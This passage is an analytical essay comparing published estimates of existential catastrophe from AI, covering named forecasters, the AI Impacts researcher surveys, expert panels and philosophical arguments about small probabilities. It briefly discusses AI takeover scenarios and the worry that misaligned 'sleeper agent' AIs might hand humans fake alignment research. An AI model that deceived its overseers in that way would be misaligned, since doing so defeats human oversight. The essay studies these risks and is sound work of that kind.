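In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a March 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observed that most online arguments about AI risk are between someone who thinks the risk is zero and someone who thinks it is any other number. Among people who are concerned, he wrote, the numbers "vary all over the place". He listed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2 percent, the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3, Christiano at 10 to 20, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35, Karnofsky at 50 and Yudkowsky at over 90. He put the average estimate among people working on alignment at about 30 percent and his own at around 33.

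The list shows how widely the estimates vary, but it is a poor record of what each person thinks because it doesn't give an outcome or deadline for any of the figures. Karnofsky's number is his answer to what Alexander calls "a somewhat related question", and the list gives Yudkowsky's only as what he "seems to think". The table below includes the outcome and time limit where the person stated them. Not everyone in the table is a safety researcher. Alexander is a writer, Amodei runs a company, and Hinton became known for his work in machine learning.

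| Person | Date | Credence | Outcome | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | 2023 | 1% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe | 100 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade |
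| Joe Carlsmith | 2022 | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | 20% | AI eliminates humanity | None stated |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | None stated |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2026 | 35% | AI takeover | Ten years |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Reported in 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom" | None reported |

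In odds, the estimates in the first and last rows are 99 to 1 against and 9,999 to 1 in favor, which differ by a factor of about a million. The table's lowest estimate comes from Belrose and Pope's essay *AI is easy to control*. They describe the danger as "a tail risk worth considering", so even they don't dismiss the weak conclusion. Steven Byrnes, a much more pessimistic safety researcher, quotes their figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

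Yampolskiy's figure is the least well documented. Scribner reports it without a date or a definition, and other writers give his estimate as 99 percent, which implies a 1 in 100 chance of survival rather than 1 in 10,000. Yudkowsky is missing from the table because he rejects giving a percentage, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

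Hinton's entry is weaker than it looks, because he was agreeing on the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent was a reasonable figure, and he added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post exactly but then changes its deadline to 2030, much as the Los Angeles Times did.

Shlegeris, who works at the safety lab Redwood Research, gave his 35 percent estimate in a comment on the Summit results. He added that he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt puts the chance of literal human extinction after a takeover at around 25 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives about a 9 percent chance of extinction through a takeover, so the gap between Shlegeris and Hubinger may be smaller than the gap between 35 and "more than 10" percent.

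### Who has revised

Three of the people on Alexander's 2023 list, including Alexander himself, have since said something new. Christiano gave his figure of 22 percent in a post shortly after the list. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, 15 of the 22 percentage points come from AI systems that humans build, and Christiano presents all of his numbers as rough personal views that change as he thinks of new considerations. His conditional warning of September 2026 didn't include a number, so it doesn't show whether the 22 percent has gone up.

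Aaronson has moved toward the pessimists without saying how far. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update". Someone who starts at 2 percent could update a lot and still be far from the strong conclusion.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Alexander put his p(doom) at 20 percent, down from 33. His main argument for optimism is much the same as in 2023. He thinks that AI capable of solving the alignment problem will probably arrive before AI capable of wiping us out, and that millions of copies of the first kind could do centuries of research in time to make the second kind safe. His main worry in 2023 was that the AIs doing this research might be sleeper agents, secretly misaligned systems that hand over a convincing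 but wrong solution.

By 2026 he had an answer to part of that worry. A misaligned AI would want its successor to share its own odd goals, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while giving humans fake results. He thinks people would have a fair chance of catching that. He also finds today's language models surprisingly friendly. He doesn't say which of these considerations, if any, lowered his estimate. In 2023 he had admitted to going back and forth "more than I can really justify".

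His 20 percent covers only the case in which AI wants to eliminate humanity and people can no longer stop it. If that doesn't happen, he sees a further 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. The chance of one or the other is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44,

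or 44 percent. Not all of the second part would count as a catastrophe that AI caused. But most of it probably would, which puts a man with a p(doom) of 20 percent surprisingly close to the strong conclusion.

Alexander also explains how he settled on 20 percent. He gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in AI development before AI becomes unstoppable. If such a pause removed the danger, his estimate would fall to 12 percent. He leaves it at 20 percent, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and partly because a pause mostly postpones the danger. But he concedes he may also be attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

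Bensinger had suspected in 2021 that this kind of pressure affects what people say in public. He wrote that a person who calls a risk improbable but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it probable sounds like a doomsday prophet. One commenter on his survey had noticed himself giving uncharacteristically low estimates of how soon transformative AI would arrive when he talked to people he thought would be put off by high numbers. Another commenter was not convinced, because three earlier surveys had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's even though they were anonymous, which should have made high answers easier to give.

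The named estimates do have a gap where we would expect such pressure to create one. Nobody in the table is between 35 and 99 percent, yet about a quarter of the Summit's respondents gave answers from 50 to 95 percent. Alexander's 2023 list had the same problem. He warned readers that it made everyone except Yudkowsky appear to be at 50 percent or below. He knew this was false, but he couldn't think of other pessimists who were both well known and on record with a number.

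## How much of the gap comes from who is asked and what is asked?

A few public estimates fall between 35 and 99 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70. Hubinger's figure is "more than 10 percent". According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the three were estimating different things. Hubinger meant the next ten years, Irving gave no time limit, and Williams meant the next three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Irving could agree if both expect most of the danger to come after 2036, and Williams might give a much lower number if he assumed that governments would step in.

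When answers differ only because the questions did, people may not actually disagree. Survey averages can also differ because the organizers asked different kinds of people. Researchers can find out how much real disagreement is left by asking many people the same question, and ideally by giving slightly different versions of it to randomly chosen groups.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research two years later. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered each person $50 to take part. About 15 percent, or 2,778 researchers, did.

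Nearly all respondents estimated the chance that the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions, picked at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table paraphrases all four questions.

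| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| If high-level machine intelligence exists, will its impact be extremely bad? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

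In the first row, the mean is more than three times the median, so comparing one survey's mean with another's median can produce a large gap even when the two sets of answers are alike.

In the second row, people gave a higher number to extinction because humans cannot control AI than another group gave to extinction from AI advances in general, although the first is just one way the second could happen. The groups were random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the wording, perhaps because losing control is easier to picture than "AI advances". The last row has the lowest mean of the four, even though "extremely bad" is a broader outcome and respondents were told to assume that the machines exist, both of which should raise the answer. Here respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which probably led them to give each one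 a lower number.

These effects are real but small compared with the differences between people. The means of the three extinction questions are within 5 points of each other, while the standard deviation of the answers to each question is 22 to 26 points. Based on these figures, the version of the question a person received explains less than 1 percent of the variation in the answers.

(Wording did much more to the dates. The same survey produced a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.)

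The respondents agreed more about safety research. Seventy percent thought society should give it higher priority than it has now, up from 49 percent in 2016. A majority also said that Stuart Russell had described an important problem when he warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem today than on other problems in AI. They were also divided about speed, as 35 percent would feel most optimistic if AI progress slowed down over the next five years and 38 percent if it sped up. Most of them seem to accept a mild form of the weak conclusion, that people should do more safety research but not necessarily at the expense of other work in AI.

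### The 2024 results

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

A small shift in answers was enough to double the median from 5 to 10 percent, because people like round numbers and few choose anything in between. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents to that question already gave 10 percent or more. Pooling all three extinction questions gives a steadier comparison, with the share who gave at least 10 percent rising from about 47 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2024.

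Portfolio also reports that 26 percent of the 2024 respondents gave an answer of at least 25 percent. So at most about a quarter of them can accept the strong conclusion, and the share is surely smaller, since many of those answers must lie between 25 and 50 percent.

The survey's response rate had dropped to 10 percent. The organizers think researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey recruits from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026.

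### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that this framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering.

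The complaint about the assumption is weaker than it seems. It applies to the question about long-run impact, which had the lowest mean of the four, but the three extinction questions don't contain the assumption.

Other surveys give some support to his broader point about framing. Only 36 percent of computational linguistics researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreeing did not require them to think that extinction was possible, or that the catastrophe was likely. Yet when AI Impacts asked for a probability, 58 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome. The two groups come from different fields, so the comparison is only suggestive, but some people who would call such an outcome implausible may well give it a 5 percent chance when asked for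 a number.

In a more worrying experiment, Karger and colleagues gave one group of college graduates examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who were asked the ordinary question.

Katja Grace replied to these and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Much of the reply concerns who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few skeptics could have quit partway through. Half of the respondents saw a question about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.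 Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for everyone. If worried people had been heavily overrepresented in the survey, this group's median should have been lower.

Some people did look at the questions and leave, as Dietterich did. There were 492 of them, about 15 percent of those who opened the survey. Suppose that every one of them thought the risk was zero. The share of people giving at least 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome would then fall from 58 to 49 percent. That is a noticeable change, but it would not turn a widespread worry into a fringe one. (Nobody can do the same calculation for the much larger number who never opened it.)

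Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that the survey attracted junior people with fewer emails to answer. Grace and colleagues confirmed this when they found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person they contacted. But the skew made little difference to the results, since 59 percent of those well-cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the conferences on AI ethics, which Grace did not address in the reply.

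Grace is less convincing on what the numbers mean. She argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that only one experiment has found the huge effect in the lightning example. This is a good answer to the suspicion that people round tiny numbers up to 5, but it doesn't help if many respondents had no stable number to begin with, and she grants that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and unreliable. As a fallback, she reasonably argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the assumption, which many people used to make, that nobody in AI was worried.

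She also concedes that the survey can't separate extinction from disempowerment. The extinction part may be small, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster when they had the chance. Newspapers that reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore left out disempowerment, which quite possibly accounts for most of that figure.

### Asking other people

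In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of an event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 percent and their mean was 50.5 percent, while the researchers' median was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Most of this gap probably comes from who attended, since people with no interest in the subject had little reason to come. But the organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would slow AI down. They also had people choose a range instead of entering a number, and they asked more than two years later, after much progress in AI.

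Interviews with insiders can also draw on an unrepresentative group. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that the group is not representative. It found its subjects through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

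The most important comparison here is between AI researchers in general and people who work on existential risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10 percent in the 2024 AI Impacts survey and 25 percent at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The Summit question stopped at 2100 and the AI Impacts question had no deadline, which should, if anything, have made the Summit figure lower. But the Summit question also covered every cause, not just AI, which could have made its figure higher.

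The rest of the difference presumably comes from the people. Existential risk attracts those who already find it likely, but they have also spent longer on the arguments, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. That is a modest difference, well short of 25 percent. (An appendix to the paper suggests a much bigger one. In one table, 71 percent of the thoughtful group gave more than 10 percent to an extremely bad outcome. But the next table puts the median of those who had thought more at 5 percent, and both can't be right if they describe the same people.)

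### Changing the outcome, the deadline or the assumptions

AI Impacts varied its wording only slightly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has much more variation. It regularly collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

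The panel first considered a fairly small disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent.

Then the panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive, all within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were these:

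| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' estimates depend heavily on which disaster they are asked about. They think the small one is more likely than not to happen by 2050, but they give the large one at most a 5 percent chance by then. A headline about "experts' fears of an AI disaster" could accurately cite either estimate.

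The deadline makes a big difference too. With rapid progress, moving it from 2030 to 2100 raises the estimate tenfold. The assumed speed of progress matters by a factor of five for the later dates, and by about twelve for 2030. Somebody who accepts the experts' figures for 2100, and who thinks there is a one in four chance of rapid progress and otherwise expects slow progress, should say

0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.04,

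or 4 percent. (The one in four is invented.) A colleague who is sure that progress will be rapid should say 10 percent. These two disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

None of these figures is a p(doom). The panel's question counts a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which would leave over 7 billion survivors, so the panel's estimates should be higher than its members' p(doom). But the question excludes disempowerment without mass death, and someone who considers that the main danger could have a p(doom) well above 10 percent.

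The panel also estimated the risk from all causes. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe to AI. Applying that share to the Summit's 25 percent would give about 17 percent for AI alone, much closer to the 10 percent of ordinary AI researchers. But attendees of a summit on existential risk probably attribute more than two thirds to AI, so 17 percent is likely too low.

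Surveys that set a low bar for catastrophe produce high estimates of its probability. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts thought that 18 of these risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The estimates in the top row of the table above are only 0.08 to 1 percent. The difference comes mostly from the survey's definition of catastrophe, which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilization. By the FBI's count, cybercrime alone cost its victims nearly $21 billion in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to more than $100 billion.

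### From takeover to extinction

Sometimes it is possible to convert one person's estimate into the terms of another's. Combining Shlegeris's 35 percent for a takeover within ten years with Greenblatt's 25 percent for extinction after a takeover gave

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875,

or roughly 9 percent for extinction. In these terms Shlegeris sounds, if anything, slightly less worried than Hubinger.

The result is rough because it combines the numbers of two people, one of whom has said only that he mostly agrees with the other. Greenblatt's estimate also covers a longer time span than Shlegeris's ten years. Some people might survive a takeover and die out much later, so the 9 percent is the chance of a takeover within ten years followed by extinction at some point. The chance of extinction within those ten years must be lower. The figure also leaves out takeovers after the first decade and extinctions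 without a takeover, such as one caused by people who used AI to design a virus.

The result also depends heavily on the 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover. An AI that had taken control might keep people alive because it cared about them a little, or because doing so took almost no resources. It might instead kill them to prevent resistance, or to use the land and energy for something else. Someone who put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 90 percent would turn the same 35 percent chance of takeover into about a 32 percent chance of extinction.

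We can also work backwards from extinction to takeover. If extinction could come only through a takeover, and Hubinger agreed with Greenblatt about how likely a takeover is to cause extinction, then Hubinger's 10 percent chance of extinction would imply a 40 percent chance of takeover. But Hubinger has not said that he agrees, and he may think a takeover would usually cause extinction. Until we know, we can't tell which of the two is more pessimistic about keeping control of AI.

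Shlegeris's relevant number for existential catastrophe is still 35 percent, rather than the 9 percent for extinction, as long as the takeover is permanent and destroys most of humanity's prospects. Converting his estimate to extinction makes it comparable with Hubinger's but doesn't make his view less alarming.

### How much disagreement is left

A good part of the difference between low and middling estimates could come from differences in the question asked. Suppose a person gives human extinction a 1 percent chance and expects slow progress in AI. Greenblatt's ratio would turn that into a 4 percent chance of takeover, and the panel's ratio between slow and rapid progress would raise it to 20 percent if progress is rapid. Both ratios come from other people and may not hold for this person, but estimates of 1, 4 and 20 percent could all describe the same opinion.

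A person who puts the risk at 25 or 35 percent can get above one half by adding a single assumption, such as that nobody regulates AI, and might then agree with Williams's 70 percent. Someone at 1 percent would have to change the question almost completely to get that high. So a skeptic at 1 percent and a pessimist at 90 percent almost certainly disagree about the world, not just about the question.

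Estimates also vary widely within surveys that ask everyone the same question. On the general extinction question in 2023, the median answer was 5 percent and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of the researchers must have answered about 20 percent or more. In 2024, almost half gave less than 10 percent, while about a quarter gave 25 percent or more. At the Summit, 59 people with a similar outlook answered one question with one deadline, and their estimates still ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

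Carefully choosing whom to ask and what to ask them can therefore bring the average estimates of different groups much closer together, but it does far less to reduce disagreement between individuals. Differences in wording explained almost none of the variation between AI researchers' estimates in 2023, and even with a common definition of doom, some safety researchers would still give estimates below 10 percent and others above 90 percent.

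## What has to be true for the weak conclusion to hold?

The weak conclusion requires that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI isn't negligible and that there is some way to lower it. Either 1 percent or 90 percent can be high enough, so people can accept the conclusion without agreeing on the number. If the claim is that people should do more than they already do, current efforts must also be inadequate.

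### Chappell's argument

Chappell wrote his argument for philosophers who dismiss AI risk, and asked them which premise they reject. Slightly condensed, the premises are these:

1. Superintelligence is only a matter of time. Nothing in principle rules it out, and we shouldn't count on politics to stop it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and it has at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years.
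2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves slowly, it is quite credible that people will lose control of their future little by little.
4. Society should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, and leaves open which precautions.

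The argument has no premise that catastrophe is likely, and its second premise includes no probability. A person can lack confidence in humanity's survival whether the chance of ruin is 5 percent or 60 percent. This makes the argument easy to accept, but it also makes it harder to see how little the fourth premise requires. If superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving within the decade and a 10 percent chance of then ruining us, the risk for the decade is only 0.1 percent.

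In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends a bar at least that low. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's accident rate, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. By that standard, 0.1 percent is 10,000 times too high. The comparison is loose, since airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and humanity would presumably develop superintelligence once. But even if the limit were a thousand times higher, 0.1 percent would still be ten times too high.

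The first premise drew the most objections. Chappell's critic, an AI researcher who posts as fergusq, thinks our starting estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives in any given decade should be far below 1 percent, because it could arrive in so many different decades. Evidence could raise that estimate, but fergusq sees almost none. In fergusq's view, today's language models are not a step toward general intelligence because they can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack.

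Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could come soon than in other decades. David Mathers, who works on forecasting, gave a rough calculation in the same discussion. A 25 percent chance of superintelligence within a hundred years, spread evenly, is 2.5 percent per decade. Even if the chance for the coming decade is a fifth of that, it is still 0.5 percent, which he thought worth worrying about, though he conceded that 25 percent might be far too high. Chappell's argument is the stronger one. To put the chance far below 1 percent, a person has to be nearly certain that current methods won't lead to superintelligence, and AI has improved a great deal since fergusq wrote in January 2026.

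Chappell had earlier made a more general argument, aimed at people with no firm view about existential risk of any kind. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk is low, while the fate of earlier hominids who met a more intelligent competitor and the opinions of many AI experts suggest that it is higher. Someone who can't tell which of these is the best guide should give each some weight, and one high estimate is then enough to keep the average up. With invented numbers, giving 90 percent of the weight to a method that puts the risk at 0.01 percent and 10 percent to one that puts it at 10 percent yields an average of about 1 percent. Chappell leaned toward 1 percent for all existential risks this century. He called such numbers basically made up and could imagine coming down to 0.1 percent, but not to a level at which there was nothing to worry about.

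### If the reassuring argument is wrong

This reasoning has a precise form, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out for risks such as asteroid impacts and particle accelerators. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability we want is then

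P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers have to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely catastrophe is if it is flawed. In Ord and colleagues' example, each of these probabilities is one in a thousand. Multiplying them gives the second half of the formula, which is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

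Now take someone who has heard a good argument that the existential risk from AI is only 0.01 percent. She is 95 percent sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 20 percent if it turned out not to be. Her overall probability should be

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0101,

or about 1 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the argument fails. She could find an even better argument, one that put the risk at zero, and as long as she trusted it no more than the first, her estimate would hardly move.

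Five percent is a reasonable allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, an important part of which was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning, which is that nobody would be around to observe a world where such collisions had been fatal. Arguments about superintelligence are based on much less physics than this safety case was.

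The 20 percent is more questionable. If it were 0.1 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would fall from about 1 percent to less than 0.015 percent. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider argument, their upper limit on the risk was lower than the original one. Ord and colleagues agree that the probability of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest term to estimate. So the formula shows that someone who would be quite worried without the reassuring argument should stay a little worried after hearing it. It gives no reason for worry to someone who wasn't worried to begin with.

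She can lower her estimate by finding a second, independent argument for safety. If she is 95 percent confident in each argument, and either alone would establish a risk of 0.01 percent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400 and her estimate drops to about 0.06 percent. But truly independent arguments are hard to find. For example, two arguments that both assume AI will improve gradually would both fail if it didn't.

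The formula also pulls down very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that puts the risk at 99 percent, and has the same 5 percent doubt and the same 20 percent to fall back on. The pessimist's overall estimate should be

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.9505,

or about 95 percent. Humanity's chance of escaping has gone up fivefold, from 1 percent to 5, but the pessimist still accepts the strong conclusion and would have to trust the argument less than about 38 percent to give it up. A little doubt is enough to lift a tiny estimate to the level of the weak conclusion, but it takes a lot of doubt to bring a very high one below one half. The formula is hardest on people near certainty. Someone with Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent and the same fallback could allow at most a 1 in 8,000 chance that the argument for doom is mistaken, even if the argument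 itself made doom certain.

Ord and colleagues argue that we can worry about a small chance of error without having to worry about everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so. Not dropping the pencil therefore looks just as dangerous, and the two tiny risks cancel out. A related problem is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets us to act on an absurd claim by making the stakes enormous. Price admits that his rule has this problem but thinks it irrelevant to AI, because experts give probabilities that are very far from tiny.

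### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this kind of reasoning holds people to too low a standard. He was criticizing Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), which drew on Ord and colleagues to argue that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. A person could be 99 percent confident in a model of the future on which little is at stake, and the remaining 1 percent could still account for most of the expected stakes.

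Chappell and Thorstad were arguing about longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the very long-term future. Longtermists often say that preventing extinction has astronomical value because so many people could live after us. Thorstad had pointed out that this depends on what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk were instead 10 percent per century forever, humanity could expect to last about nine more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would add only one more. Thorstad had concluded that the hypothesis is probably false. Chappell replied that this isn't enough, because even a 1 percent chance that it is true would leave a great deal at stake.

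Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that nobody has given him a reason for the 1 percent. If a critic says that a claim is implausible and poorly supported, replying that it surely deserves *some* probability adds no evidence. The same reply could be made for any claim. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The stakes would be enormous, but he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

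He thinks very low probabilities are normal for specific claims about the far future. There are countless such claims, most of them exclude one another, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one. The time of perils hypothesis, in the versions that yield astronomical values, is also several claims at once: that risk is startlingly high today, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. If each had a 10 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole would have a chance of 1 in 10,000. (The 10 percent is invented.)

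Longtermists also tend to use the same defense against several objections, including doubts about whether tiny probabilities of huge payoffs should guide our choices. Each use multiplies the expected value by another small number. Thorstad allows that the defense may work once, but a dozen uses at 1 percent each would multiply the expected value by 10^−24.

Chappell answered in the comments, which a copy of Thorstad's post preserves. He said that Thorstad had misread him. His post was about how to calculate expected value under uncertainty, and its 1 percent was an illustration. The mistake he was warning against was to pick the single most plausible model of the future and ignore what the others imply. As for burden of proof, he thought that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to start with. Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and demand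 extensive argument from everyone else. (A house fire is implausible too, in the sense that you don't expect one, but you still buy insurance.)

Thorstad replied that academic philosophers already know uncertainty matters, and that he leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because he hasn't given enough argument to support them. He added that most of his academic readers are even less confident in longtermist claims than he is. One journal editor had rejected one of his papers, saying the arguments it criticized were too poor to discuss.

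Chappell is right that a hypothesis isn't safe to ignore just because it has been shown to be probably false, and Thorstad is right that 1 percent needs a defense as much as any other number. Chappell had conceded in his original post that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they sincerely think it warranted. Their remaining disagreement is about the time of perils itself, which Mathers noticed differs from the Christmas carols in an important way. People generally don't want humanity to die out, so they have a lasting motive to bring the risk down and keep it down, whereas nobody has a comparable motive to tie everyone up and sing.

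### Counting only people now alive

Most of this dispute doesn't bear on the weak conclusion, which doesn't depend on the time of perils hypothesis or on any guess about how many trillions of people might live later. A risk that AI will kill or permanently disempower people now living would warrant attention even if humanity had no long future to lose.

Shulman and Thornley make the case on these terms in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives a 17 percent chance of at least one, or about 1.85 percent per decade. They count a catastrophe as global if it kills at least 5 billion people, which is at least five ninths of everyone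 alive. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

By the same method, AI alone would account for about 0.6 percentage points. That is probably too high as a risk of death, because Ord's 10 percent also includes futures in which AI disempowers people without killing them. Spreading the risk evenly over ten decades is also a guess. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, AI would still be more than half as dangerous to the average American as traffic.

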